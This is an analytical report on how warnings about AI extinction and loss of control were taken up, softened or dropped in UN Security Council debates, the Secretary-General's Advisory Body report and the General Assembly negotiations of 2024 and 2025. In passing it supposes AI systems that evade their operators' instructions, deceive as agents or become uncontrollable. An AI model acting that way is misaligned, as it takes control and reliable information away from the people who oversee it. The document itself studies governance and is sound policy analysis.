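| Russia | No | Western misuse of AI, digital inequality | Questioned the choice of forum |
| Switzerland | No | Disinformation, cyber operations, bias | Wanted the Council to monitor AI, guided by the Assembly on law |
| United Arab Emirates | No | Extremism, attacks on infrastructure, bias | No objection |
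| United Kingdom | Only unspecified "risks to humanity" | Weapons of mass destruction, disinformation | Said AI would affect the Council's work |
| United States | No | Disinformation, cyber operations, censorship | Welcomed further Council discussions |

The five members counted as taking up extinction or loss of control are Albania, China, Ecuador, Japan and Mozambique. This count is generous, because Japan's minister said only that people should control AI and "not the other way around", and Albania's ambassador distanced himself somewhat from those who warned of risks to civilisation. He added, though, that the speed of AI raised serious questions, "and rightly", because even its designers often could not explain its results.

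Ecuador's ambassador, Hernán Pérez Loose, made the remarks closest to Zeng's. He told the Council about the alignment problem, which he described as the question of how to ensure that AI's discoveries "will serve us rather than destroy us". He attributed this concept to AI researchers in general and did not mention Zeng. He also compared today's researchers with Einstein and Oppenheimer. His only proposal for AI as a whole was a binding legal framework, for which Ecuador was already campaigning.

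Mozambique's deputy foreign minister, Manuel Gonçalves, said that some AI models already had abilities beyond their creators' understanding and control. He also described AI models as machines that program themselves in a continuous loop of self-improvement, which was an exaggeration in 2023, when engineers still designed and trained each new model. He said it would be crucial to negotiate a treaty to govern and monitor the use of AI if "credible evidence" emerged that it posed an existential risk.

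The UN's press summary, *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*, omits this condition. In it, Mozambique notes the credible evidence of a risk and therefore wants an agreement. The verbatim record shows that Gonçalves was talking about evidence that might appear later. He had just heard Zeng assert an extinction risk, and he still treated the risk as unproven.

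Gonçalves did not say what evidence would be enough or who would judge it. The evidence would have to come before any extinction, so it would be indirect, such as a test in which an AI system evades its operators' instructions. Clark had just asked governments to develop tests of this general kind. No speaker linked his request to Mozambique's condition, although testing was the most practical way to find out whether that condition had been met.

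China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, spoke about loss of control more directly than any other permanent member. He said states must prevent AI from running away like a wild horse and must prevent risks beyond human control. He said they should strengthen the evaluation of AI throughout its life cycle, so that humankind can "press the pause button at critical moments". He wanted humans to be able to stop AI, but did not propose that anyone pause its development. He also wanted each country to be free to govern AI according to its own conditions, and he objected to countries obstructing others' technological development.

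Zhang thanked both briefers, but there is little reason to think his position came from them. Clark had pointed out that China's new rules on generative AI already relied on testing. Zeng works at a Chinese state academy, so he and the government may well have influenced each other before the meeting, but neither said so in the Council.

Switzerland's ambassador, Pascale Baeriswyl, quoted Zeng's line that AI should "never, ever pretend to be human" to back her call for human-centred AI. Almost any government could support that principle, and she left out what he had said about extinction. She had opened her speech with a remark by Ameca, a humanoid robot, that begins "I believe", the kind of phrase Zeng had just criticised chatbots for using.

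Many speakers had probably prepared their remarks before they heard the briefings. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Polyanskiy, said he had consulted a chatbot while preparing his speech, and Brazil's ambassador, Sérgio França Danese, read out a paragraph he had generated with ChatGPT. A prepared speech leaves little room to answer an unexpected claim about extinction, so the lack of a reply to Zeng does not prove that ten governments had considered and rejected his argument.

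### Whether the Council should deal with AI at all

França Danese thought it premature to see AI mainly as a question of peace and security, because most of its effects would come from civilian uses. He warned against "overly" securitising it, or treating it as a security threat, which would concentrate the discussion in the 15-member Security Council. He thought the General Assembly, where every state has a seat, was better suited to a long-term discussion. Ghana's ambassador, Harold Agyeman, similarly argued that all UN members had an equal stake in how AI developed.

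Neither of them called AI harmless. França Danese wanted a "very stern warning" about AI and weapons of mass destruction, and he mentioned reports that AI-assisted systems could devise new poisonous compounds within hours. He objected to letting a few states decide for the rest, and that objection applied to Zeng's proposal as much as to Britain's meeting.

Polyanskiy went further and questioned whether AI had any special connection with international peace and security. He noted that the briefers had described an early-stage technology with far more unknowns than knowns, and concluded that the Security Council was not an obvious place to discuss it. He said states should first establish the nature and scale of the risks through a professional scientific discussion, which was likely to take years. Clark, by contrast, had presented the uncertainty as a reason for governments to start testing.

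To support his case, Polyanskiy read out the chatbot's answer when asked whether AI threatens international peace and security. It listed cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and disinformation. He then claimed that artificial intelligence agreed with him that the connection was "somewhat artificial", although the answer had named three threats.

Polyanskiy's point about duplication was stronger, since states were already discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva and cybersecurity in a General Assembly working group. But the mandates of those talks did not cover superintelligence. Russia also opposed any supranational body to oversee AI, which conflicted with the more powerful versions of the entity Guterres had in mind. Polyanskiy did agree with Clark that governments had fallen behind the private sector and should take a larger part in deciding what happened to AI.

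### No text and no working group

The meeting lasted two hours and ten minutes. Members adopted no resolution, presidential statement or other text.

Zeng needed a Council member to take up his proposal, but none mentioned it. Zhang came closest, saying that the Council could study the use and effects of AI in conflicts, but he did not suggest a permanent group or include superintelligence in the studies. Brazil, Ghana and Russia had reasons to resist any standing Council body on AI. Zeng argued that experts would agree more easily, but that did not address the complaint that 178 states would have no seat.

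Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) covers the Council's work on AI up to late August 2025 and mentions no expert group like the one Zeng wanted. At an informal meeting that April, a member the forecast does not name suggested that the whole Council could periodically review threats from new technologies, a task some of its committees already had. Nothing connects this suggestion with Zeng, and a periodic review would be less than he asked for. The Council continued to invite outside speakers to themed meetings, including one that France convened in September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

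## What did safety-minded members win in the Secretary-General's Advisory Body?

Secretary-General Guterres gave his High-level Advisory Body on AI a year to recommend how the world should govern the technology. Its 39 members included Zeng Yi, who had warned the Security Council about human extinction three months before his appointment, and Jaan Tallinn, who had funded research on such dangers for more than a decade. In September 2024 the members decided not to recommend an international AI agency. They agreed that states might need one later and that the prospect of uncontrollable AI could be a reason to start creating it. They mentioned extinction only as a fear others had expressed to them.

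### Who sat on the Body

Guterres first proposed the Body in 2020, according to its final report, the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). Governments and anyone who answered a public call could nominate candidates. Experts could also nominate themselves until 31 August 2023, according to the UN's *Multistakeholder Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*. The UN's *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI* reports over 2,000 nominations, while a set of UN slides, also titled *Governing AI for Humanity*, reports more than 1,800 nominees from 128 countries. Both figures may be right, since several people can nominate the same expert.

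Guterres chose 38 members and a secretary, from 33 countries. In his terms of reference, he asked for a balance of gender, age, region and expertise, but not of opinion about how dangerous AI is. Members served in a personal capacity, but many held senior posts. The United Nations' *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023) lists the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI and the director of an AI centre at the Moscow State Institute of International Relations. Reuters' *United Nations creates advisory body to address AI governance* (2023) highlights executives from Sony, OpenAI and Microsoft.

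Zeng, Tallinn and James Manyika had all signed the May 2023 statement that said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Manyika, a Google executive, co-chaired the Body with Carme Artigas, then a Spanish government official. Tallinn had helped found the Future of Life Institute and a centre at Cambridge that studies existential risk. He had also invested early in DeepMind and Anthropic, so he stood to profit from the companies whose technology he warned about. He is not listed among the Body's donors, who were mostly governments.

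Other members were known for their work on harms that AI was already causing. Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist, had found racist and sexist material in AI training data. Nighat Dad, a Pakistani lawyer, ran an organisation that helps women facing online abuse. Alondra Nelson had led the White House's work on the "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights".

Guterres emphasised present harms when he introduced the Body on 26 October 2023. In the United Nations' *Press Remarks Launching High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he described watching himself give a speech in flawless Chinese, a language he does not speak. According to the United Nations' *UN Secretary-General launches AI Advisory Body on risks, opportunities, and international governance* (2023), he said that, "without entering into a host of doomsday scenarios", malicious use of AI could already weaken trust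 in institutions and threaten democracy. The members first met the next day, so this emphasis did not come from them.

### From the interim report to the final one

The members published an interim report on 21 December 2023. Kaye (2024), in *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report*, points out that they produced its thirty pages only two months after the Body was formed. They proposed seven functions for international governance, including scanning the horizon for risks and helping countries share data, computing capacity and talent. The United Nations' *UN AI Advisory Body calls for grounding artificial intelligence in universal principles* (2023) describes these as tasks for "a potential institution", and the members had not decided who would do them.

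They then met in Geneva in March 2024 and in Singapore in May. They also held 18 expert consultations, which they called deep dives, with more than 500 participants. Three were on peace and security, two on agriculture, and others on subjects such as children, gender, health and copyright. None had loss of control or extinction in its title, though the sessions on security or on the direction of the technology may have touched on them. In February they also consulted Mila, the Montreal institute that Yoshua Bengio founded. The United Nations report gives the date of that consultation but not what anyone said.

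The final report came out on 19 September 2024, according to the United Nations' *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024). *The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024), by Global Partners Digital, which had supported the members' work, notes that the guiding principles had not changed. The main change was in the institutions.

| | Interim report, December 2023 | Final report, September 2024 |
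|---|---|---|
| Guiding principles | Five | The same five |
| How members sorted risks | By who is vulnerable | By who is vulnerable, with a revised list |
| What they proposed | Seven functions | Seven recommendations |
| New institutions | Tasks for "a potential institution" | A scientific panel, a policy dialogue and a small UN office, among others, but no agency for now |

The panel would publish a yearly report on AI's capabilities and risks, and extra reports when new dangers emerged. Governments, companies and others would meet twice a year in the policy dialogue, where states could voluntarily share information about serious AI incidents. The office would support both and report to the Secretary-General. A fourth proposal was an exchange for technical standards. By June 2024 the main standards bodies had adopted 117 standards on AI, but they had no agreed definition of "safety". The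 other three recommendations, on training, money and data, were mainly about spreading the benefits of AI to poorer countries.

Parts of this package could be useful to someone worried about loss of control. The United Nations report makes "risk thresholds and safety frameworks" an early priority for the dialogue, and the standards exchange would keep a register of ways to evaluate AI systems. Jack Clark had complained to the Security Council about the lack of such standards. But the new bodies would have no power to inspect a company or stop it from releasing a system.

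### How the members wrote about risk

The members thought it "a fool's errand" to try to list every AI risk for all time. They sorted risks by whether AI could harm individuals, politics and society, the economy, or the environment. Their examples in the United Nations report include biased hiring, faked videos, autonomous weapons, concentrated economic power and AI's energy use.

Their practical reason was that the phrase "risk to safety" describes what could go wrong, but not who would suffer, where they live or who should be held accountable. A government that starts with children, for example, is more likely to ask what addictive products do to them and whether a company should test its AI on them at all. The members also argued that AI policy would miss the concerns of much of humanity if only some countries helped make it. They had looked at seven major AI initiatives outside the UN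 and found that seven countries belonged to all of them and 118 to none.

This argument is strong for harms that fall mostly on particular groups, but it gives a government little help with extinction, which would affect everyone. The "loss of human autonomy" entry in the members' list, next to manipulation and surveillance, concerns people's freedom to make their own choices. The list has no entry for AI that people cannot stop, and mass death could fit only indirectly, for example under AI's interaction with chemical, biological and nuclear systems.

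The members wrote that some of the people they had consulted expected AI to bring boundless benefits, while others feared division, unemployment "and even extinction". A footnote links to the statement that Zeng, Tallinn and Manyika had signed. The members wrote that discussions about AI "often resolve into extremes". They said they did not know which future was more likely and would concentrate on the near term, "based on science and grounded in fact".

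Three of the members had therefore signed a warning that their own report now presented as one of two extremes. They may not have liked the passage, since the report is a "majority consensus" and members did not have to endorse every point. The passage is also a little unfair to the statement, which made no prediction. People can have good reason to prepare for a disaster even if they are unsure it will happen.

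The members were more definite that nobody understands AI well enough "to fully control its outputs or predict its evolution", and they used this as an argument for global governance. Clark had told the Council much the same, though neither he nor the members were describing a loss of control.

The members were most definite about weapons. The United Nations report rules out automating decisions to kill, on legal and moral grounds, and urges states to finish negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. It also calls for "clear red lines" against unlawful military uses, such as letting AI select and attack targets by itself. About 120 states already supported a treaty, so the members were not asking for much more than many governments already wanted.

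### Loss of control came thirteenth of fourteen

The members asked the UN technology envoy's office to survey experts about AI risks. Between 13 and 25 May 2024, 348 people from 68 countries replied. About half were nationals of countries in the UN's Western group, which includes Western Europe, the United States, Canada and Australia. Only 127 said they had technical expertise in training or developing AI.

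Respondents rated how concerned they were that each of 14 kinds of harm would become substantially more serious or widespread in the next 18 months. They chose from five answers, ranging from "not concerned" to "very concerned". The table combines the top two answers, as charted in the United Nations report.

| Kind of harm | Concerned or very concerned |
|---|---|
| Damage to information, such as disinformation | 78% |
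| Use by states in armed conflict | 75% |
| Inequality from concentrated control of AI | 74% |
| Malicious use by criminals, terrorists and other non-state groups | 72% |
| Discrimination, especially against marginalised communities | 67% |
| Use by states that harms individuals | 65% |
| Human rights violations | 61% |
| Use by companies that harms customers | 61% |
| Wrong information in critical fields, such as medicine | 58% |
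| Environmental harm | 55% |
| Violation of intellectual property | 54% |
| Harm to workers | 52% |
| Unintended autonomous actions, such as loss of human control | 42% |
| Unintended interactions among AI systems | 38% |

Forty-two per cent of respondents worried about unintended autonomous actions. Sixteen per cent of all respondents were "very concerned", and 14 per cent were not concerned at all. Loss of control was one example in this item, alongside deception by AI agents, so respondents did not rate it separately. The survey had no item for extinction.

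The low ranking is decent evidence that these experts did not expect loss of control to become a pressing problem by the end of 2025, but poor evidence of their views about the longer term. Zeng had told the Council that making a superintelligence safe might take decades of research, and someone who agreed could still tick "slightly concerned" for the next year and a half. The survey also had no question about how bad each harm could become, so a respondent could think a harm unlikely but still consider it the worst on the list.

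The sample may also represent people connected to the Body better than it represents AI experts in general. The envoy's office invited people from its own contacts and the Body's, including participants in the deep dives, then added others to improve the regional balance.

In this survey, respondents from outside the Western group were more concerned about loss of control than those within it, although some critics regard it as a rich country's worry. On the five-point scale, non-Western respondents gave unintended autonomous actions an average of 3.28, against 2.95 from the Western group, whose average for this harm was the lowest of all 14. The gap between the two groups was wider on only one other item, inaccurate information in critical fields. Women were also more concerned than men, at 3.26 against 3.01, though they rated every harm higher than men did.

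The members used the survey mainly to argue that people from different regions should help define shared risks. They acknowledged that fewer than half of the experts were concerned about unintended harms. But they added that one in six of those who were very concerned expected AI agents, which act with little supervision, to have some of the most surprising or significant effects by 2025.

### No agency for now

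Guterres had spoken in favour of a UN entity for AI before he appointed Zeng and Tallinn, so the idea of an agency did not come from them. His terms of reference said the members' second report might include detailed recommendations on the "functions, form, and timelines" of a new agency. Under the same terms, the members had to respect the prerogatives of states and of industry.

The members considered an agency but decided against recommending one "currently". They explain in the United Nations report that their consultations had made clear that the case for an agency with powers of reporting, monitoring, verification and enforcement "has not been made thus far", and that governments had little appetite for an expensive new organisation. The members also wanted proposals that the UN could realistically carry out within a year.

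Of the reasons given, only the claim that nobody had made the case for an agency could be about the danger of AI. The others concern money, politics and speed, and would apply however dangerous AI was. The members left open whether they thought the risk was too small to justify an agency or only expected governments to refuse to pay for one.

They gave more thought to the comparison with nuclear power. The International Atomic Energy Agency helps states with peaceful nuclear technology, and in return they accept inspections. The members thought this bargain would be hard to copy for AI. Nuclear energy depends on materials found only in some places, and states control much of what is needed to use it, whereas AI has a huge range of uses and its most powerful capabilities are held by companies as well as states. Nuclear weapons are also expensive to build and difficult to hide, and the members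 did not expect AI weapons to be either.

This is convincing for small AI systems, which almost anyone can copy, but less so for frontier AI. The members themselves wrote that a handful of companies made the main decisions about AI, and that none of the 100 most powerful computing clusters able to train large models was in a developing country. They admitted the cluster count was a rough measure, because most such clusters lack the chips that advanced AI needs. Inspectors might be able to watch a few dozen data centres, even though they could not watch every laptop.

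The members may have had this in mind when they set their condition for an agency. "If the risks of AI become more serious, and more concentrated," they wrote, "it might become necessary" for states to consider an institution with enforcement powers. They did not explain "concentrated", but it could mean that the danger comes from a few very capable systems, which an agency could inspect more easily than millions of ordinary ones.

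They then named three developments that could justify starting a formal process:

- the prospect that someone will develop "uncontrollable or uncontainable" AI systems
- the release of systems that nobody can trace back to a person, company or state
- signs of "superintelligence", which they thought no AI system of 2024 possessed

An agency might then set safety standards, monitor AI systems that could threaten international peace, investigate incidents, check that states keep their promises and coordinate the response to an emergency. The members also saw a possible need for a worldwide way to formalise red lines. They said AI research "may one day" need limits like those on human cloning.

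This is the most that people worried about loss of control got from the United Nations report, and it is more than a token mention. States could act on the prospect of an uncontrollable system without waiting for one to exist. The three developments also begin to define what might count as the "credible evidence" that Mozambique had set as its condition for a treaty.

Still, they called these only "possible thresholds" and gave nobody the job of deciding whether AI had crossed one. The scientific panel could commission research on the question, but states would decide whether to act. Two governments could read the same research and disagree about whether uncontrollable AI was in prospect, and a government with a leading AI company would have reason to say it was not.

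The members wrote that, because AI is fast and opaque, waiting for a threat to emerge "may mean that any response will come too late". They proposed regular scientific assessments and policy talks that would "ensure that the world is not surprised". That is too optimistic, because although an annual report and two meetings a year might give warning of a slow change, states would still have to build the agency after the warning came. The members' own example of how such rules develop is chemical weapons, where governments took from the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907 until 1993 to reach a full convention.

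### What can be traced to particular people

*Governing AI for Humanity*, the Advisory Body's report, says that it "has many authors". It mentions the views of "some Advisory Body members" in a passage about AI's effects on society, but does not name them. Near the end, it comes closest to describing how it was drafted: "Sometimes we hesitated: Should we be pragmatic and focus on what seems feasible?" The alternative was to "aim high with lofty ambition", and the members claimed to have done both. On the agency, at least, they recommended what seemed feasible and left the more ambitious option to a discussion of the future.

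The report cites the extinction statement in a footnote, which shows that researchers' public warnings reached the members. The members also compared AI researchers with the scientists of the early nuclear age, and found it "telling" that in both cases leading scientists were among those calling most strongly for limits. But the members could have learned of the statement without Zeng or Tallinn, because it had been public since May 2023 and Guterres had cited such warnings before he appointed anyone.

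The wording is also weak evidence of Zeng's influence. He had used the word "superintelligence" in the Council, and it appears among the three developments, but it had been in common use since Bostrom's 2014 book. The scientific panel somewhat resembles the Security Council working group of experts that Zeng requested, but it is much more like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which the members cite and which Guterres had already suggested as a model.

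Zeng, Tallinn or Manyika may well have argued for naming uncontrollable AI as a reason to create an agency. They had shown more public concern about such dangers than most people, and members who worked mainly on present harms had less reason to insist on it. But others could have written the passage, since Guterres had asked the members to consider an agency, and anyone thinking about when the world might need one would probably have thought of AI that escapes human control.

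In the summary of the United Nations report, the members wrote that their calculations about a larger institution "may change" if the risks become more acute. In the matching paragraph of the main text, they wrote "will change". The difference may reflect a disagreement. Someone may have fought for the stronger verb, or softened it in the summary, which busy diplomats were most likely to read. An editor may also have missed the inconsistency.

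## Did the warnings enter the texts that states negotiated in 2024 and 2025?

The General Assembly adopted its four main texts on civilian AI between March 2024 and August 2025, and none of them mentions extinction or loss of control. The closest reference is a sentence in the Global Digital Compact about "new risks for humanity". In two of the negotiations, diplomats considered asking a scientific panel for early warnings but dropped the idea before adoption. They kept the panel, but many governments that supported it seemed more worried about being left behind by AI than about losing control of it.

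### The American and Chinese resolutions

The United States led the work on resolution 78/265, which the General Assembly adopted without a vote on 21 March 2024. More than 120 other states backed it, according to *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (Mishra, 2024). The American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, said when she introduced it that AI "poses existential, universal challenges". The United Nations summary of the meeting mentions "existential challenges", which a reader could easily take to mean extinction. But in the longer quotation in SC Magazine's *UN resolution on AI encourages measures against malicious use*, her example was deepfakes that undermine political debate, so she probably meant that the challenges were very serious.

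The UN General Assembly's resolution *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* comes closest to the warnings in its preamble, where states recognised that badly designed or malicious AI could increase "the potential risk for accidents". These words come near the end of a long list that starts with setbacks to sustainable development and includes digital divides, discrimination and invasions of privacy. In the operative part, states encouraged one another to have AI systems tested for risks before use. Jack Clark had asked the Security Council for something similar eight months earlier, but governments and companies were widely discussing such tests by then, so the match is weak evidence that he influenced the text.

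States put development first. They resolved to close the gaps in digital technology between and within countries, and to promote safe AI to speed up progress on the 2030 Agenda, the UN's plan for sustainable development.

China led the second resolution, 78/311, which the Assembly adopted on 1 July 2024. It had over 140 co-sponsors after four rounds of consultations, according to *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024), a report in the Chinese state-run China Daily. Its subject is capacity-building, the UN's term for the training, money and technology that help poorer countries do things for themselves. JURIST's *UN General Assembly adopts draft resolution to bridge AI gap* (2024) lists knowledge-sharing and public and private funding among its methods. The American Society of International Law notes that the resolution calls for a "fair business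 environment" and does not address military uses. The call for fairness recalls what China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council in 2023, when he complained that some countries obstruct the technological development of others.

Resolution 78/311 has no passage on mass death or loss of control. Its closest provision is a general requirement that AI be ethical and respect human rights and international law. Zhang had also warned the Council about loss of control, though a resolution on capacity-building was not an obvious place for that warning. China chose the subject, which suggests that capacity-building was the AI issue it most wanted to lead on in the Assembly.

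### How the Compact lost its early warning

In September 2024, states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology, as an annex to a broader declaration, the Pact for the Future. Sweden and Zambia ran the talks. Their zero draft of 1 April, the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024), reflected the concerns of safety researchers more closely than the adopted version did.

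The section on AI began with "new risks for humanity, some of which are yet unknown". A scientific panel would report every six months and, "as necessary, provide early warning". An annual dialogue would include experts from government AI safety institutes, which test advanced AI models. It would also promote standards developed through AI safety summits such as Britain's.

Much of this was gone from the first revision six weeks later. The revised text, in Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact* (2024), has a panel with no fixed timetable and no early warnings. The table compares the two drafts with the adopted Compact.

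| | Zero draft, 1 April 2024 | First revision, 15 May 2024 | Adopted, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | "New risks for humanity", in the section on AI | Nearly the same words, in the introduction to the whole Compact | Kept in the introduction |
| Safety | Annual dialogue with AI safety institutes | Contact group of officials "responsible for AI safety and governance" | Dialogue for governments and all interested groups |
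| Panel's independence | "Independent" assessments | The same | "Independent" added to the Panel's name |
| Panel's policy role | Six-monthly reports and early warning | Reports, and help with "mitigation measures" | Assessments of impact, risk and opportunity |
| Military AI | Dialogue limited to standards on "non-military AI safety" | No exclusion in the section on AI | Whole Compact limited to the non-military domain |

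The sentence about humanity is more prominent in the introduction, but there it covers all emerging technologies and no longer introduces a commitment on AI. It is also vague, because "risks for humanity" could include extinction or just mean risks for people in general.

A few changes in May strengthened the Compact on safety. The drafters added "effective human oversight" to its principles and asked the panel to contribute to ways of reducing risk. But they also softened the UN's role. Digital Watch's *Revised version of Global Digital Compact draft made available* (2024) notes that the aim to "govern" emerging technologies became an aim to "enhance international governance" of them. The UN's role in supporting that governance changed from "central" to "vital".

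The drafts do not identify who asked for these edits. Some early reactions suggest that developing countries did not remove the language on safety to make room for development. A commentary published by the South Centre (2024), a research organisation of developing countries, said the proposal for a panel that would serve as an "early warning system" was timely. Singapore, speaking for a group of small states, praised the zero draft as a "comprehensive roadmap", according to Global Policy UN Watch's *Global Digital Compact (GDC) Zero Draft* (2024). But developing countries had a reason to dislike a dialogue built around AI safety institutes, because only a few countries, most of them rich, had one in 2024. The first revision called for "the full and equal participation of all countries" instead.

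### Eight months of talks on the Panel's terms

The Compact created the Panel and the Global Dialogue in principle but left the details to a further resolution. The ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain, Maritza Chan Valverde and Héctor José Gómez Hernández, co-facilitated the talks from January 2025. The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) set out what they had heard in two rounds with member states and one with outside groups. It brought back the idea that the Panel would scan the horizon and "offer early warnings on rapidly evolving AI technologies".

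Nineteen days later, the zero draft called only for "timely and adaptive outputs that address rapid advancements in the field". The first revision shortened this to "timely and responsive" assessments, and the second also dropped the word "timely".

The first revision also let the Panel issue short thematic briefs alongside its annual report, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), an account by a civil society project on digital policy. In the adopted text, the Panel's work "amounts to" one annual report "including" thematic briefs. Read strictly, this could mean an urgent finding has to wait for the next report, though the co-chairs can still raise it in their updates to the Assembly, which they give up to twice a year.

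The table shows the main changes to resolution 79/325 during its negotiation. The zero draft's wording comes from comments by the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025), a business lobby group, which reproduced the draft's operative paragraphs. The other columns use the texts issued through the UN General Assembly process.

| | Zero draft, 19 March 2025 | Second revision, 4 June | Fourth revision, 17 July | Adopted, 26 August |
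|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | "Opportunities, risks, capabilities, and impacts" | "Opportunities, risks, and impacts" | As in June | As in June |
| Safety | Not a topic of the Dialogue | Safe AI and "robust human oversight" are topics | As in June | As in June |
| Panel's independence | Secretary-General appoints 20 experts and the Assembly elects 40 advisers; all must disclose their interests | Secretary-General proposes a "closed list" of 40 to the Assembly; disclosure is only encouraged | Secretary-General proposes a list; disclosure is compulsory; no reference to states' nominations | As in July, but with "due consideration" for states' nominations |
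| Panel's policy role | Annual report on research trends | "Policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" annual report | As in June | As in June |
| Next text on AI governance | None | A chapter in the review of the Compact | A negotiated declaration | "Common understandings", reached through consultations |
| Military AI | No exclusion in the operative paragraphs | Mentioned only as a limit of the Compact | Excluded from the work of the Panel and the Dialogue | As in July |

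The phrase "robust human oversight" is the closest that resolution 79/325 comes to mentioning loss of control. It was added in the first revision, so somebody asked for it in April or May 2025. But human oversight can equally mean that an official checks a computer's decision on a welfare claim, and UNESCO's recommendation had included it as a principle since 2021. The resolution lists it only as one aspect of the sixth of seven topics for discussion.

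### Who asked for what

The Group of 77 and China, the bloc of developing countries for which Tony Oweke negotiated, made the clearest demands on record. Five days before the zero draft, the Group of 77 (2025) asked for a plenary of government representatives and a bureau elected by states, with independent scientists in working groups. It "strongly" rejected a separate committee to select the experts.

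The first revision created a "Plenary on AI", a new body under the Assembly that would meet twice a year, discuss the Panel's work and elect half of the committee that appointed the Panel's members. The timing and the word "plenary" suggest that the bloc got part of what it wanted, although the drafters kept a selection committee. CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) records that the second revision removed both the plenary and the committee. According to Oweke, richer countries opposed any channel for guidance from governments, which probably explains why the plenary lasted less than three weeks. Only the Assembly's dialogue with the co-chairs remains, and it is meant "to hear views".

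Removing the plenary helped researchers who worry about loss of control, because a government body that could direct the Panel's work might have steered it away from findings that some states disliked.

States kept some influence over who sits on the Panel. Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) sent out the fourth revision on 17 July and gave delegations until one o'clock the next afternoon to object. At least one probably did, since *AI governance cooperation* (2025), a reposted list of the UN's documents, includes a fifth revision dated 1 August. The final text restored a request, missing from the July draft, that the Secretary-General consider states' nominations. In *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger*, Rahimi-Midani (2025) reports that Iran said the selection of experts "must remain firmly under the authority of Member States". He writes that other governments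 quietly shared this view, so any objection may have come from one of them instead.

In its comments, ICC proposed that the Panel do no new research of its own and instead "synthesize, distil and collate" existing information. Six weeks later, the first revision limited the Panel to "synthesising and analysing existing research", in CADE's words. The change came after the request and the wording is similar, which meets two of the four checks for influence. But the zero draft had already described the annual report as "synthesizing key AI research trends", so the drafters may only have tidied up their own text rather than followed ICC's proposal.

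The source of "non-prescriptive", which first appeared in the second revision, is harder to find. In their letter of 4 June, the co-facilitators said they had based that draft on edits by member states and on "bridging proposals" to settle disagreements (United Nations, 2025). "Non-prescriptive" resembles the climate panel's description of its own work as relevant to policy without prescribing it. The term allows the Panel to report that AI systems are becoming harder to control, but makes it difficult for the Panel to recommend a treaty or a ban. It is also unclear from the published drafts who asked to exclude military AI.

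Researchers had few chances to argue for changes to the wording. The United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* lists two events for outside groups, a consultation on 18 February and an information session on 2 April. Rahimi-Midani says these groups had only a couple of hours each time and governments held the other talks among themselves. Outsiders could also send written proposals. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), for instance, updated its white paper on the Panel's design to take account of the zero draft. In June, Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) welcomed improvements in the first revision but raised serious concerns about whether the new bodies would be transparent and effective.

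The last demand concerned what would follow the Dialogue. The Group of 77 wanted it to produce policy recommendations and "shared governance frameworks", while ICC wanted non-binding results so that the Dialogue would not be "drawn into negotiations over wording". The drafters planned a separate Assembly resolution on AI governance in the third revision and a declaration in the fourth, but in the end states promised only consultations to agree on common understandings in 2027. This matters for the warnings because a resolution or declaration would have given states a fixed occasion to turn the Panel's findings into commitments.

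### Was the Panel the researchers' main gain?

There is a reasonable case that the warnings contributed to the creation of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Minkara (2026), writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, calls the Panel the "direct product" of a recommendation by the Advisory Body, on which Zeng Yi and Jaan Tallinn sat. IISD's *UN Secretary-General proposes experts to serve on scientific panel on AI* gives a similar history. According to CADE's *Launch of open call for Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, Guterres listed AI safety among the core fields of expertise when he invited applications.

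The Advisory Body probably helped to design the Panel without being the first to think of it. Guterres had named the climate panel as a possible model in July 2023, before he appointed any of the Body's members. The Compact's zero draft already included a scientific panel in April 2024, more than five months before the Body published its final recommendations. The Body's interim report of December 2023 may still have shaped the draft, since it proposed scanning the horizon for risks and the draft used similar language.

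The Panel also resembles Bengio's International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after Britain's summit. Both gather existing research without recommending policies. The report's first full edition came out in January 2025, after states had agreed to create the Panel, so it could have influenced only the details. Neither the elements paper nor resolution 79/325 mentions the report. Bengio's report concentrates on the risks of general-purpose AI, whereas the Panel must also assess opportunities, and the drafters dropped "capabilities" from the Panel's list of subjects.

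Developing countries had their own reasons for liking the climate panel. The Group of 77 cited it and the equivalent body for biodiversity as precedents for scholarships and training, and wanted a similar role for governments in the AI Panel. It also insisted that the AI Panel keep its focus on sustainable development. When the Assembly adopted the resolution in August, the Group of 77 listed capacity-building "first and foremost" among its priorities. China called it a "core issue" for the Panel when the Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The European Union and the United Kingdom emphasised independence and scientific quality.

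None of these statements mentions catastrophe. Delegations may have had other reasons that they did not give in public, and some governments simply wanted reliable information. At a UN meeting in June 2026, one delegate said that member states needed the kind of assessment that "separates evidence from speculation", according to a United Nations transcript. Both people who believe the warnings and people who doubt them could support the Panel for that reason.

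By then the United States had turned against the Panel. It asked for a recorded vote on the members, in which 117 states voted in favour and only Paraguay joined it in voting no, according to the United Nations. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* (2025) contrasts American opposition to UN governance of AI in September 2025 with American leadership of resolution 78/265 only 18 months earlier. The Panel therefore depended on a large majority of states, many with little AI industry of their own, and the promise of inclusion helped win their support.

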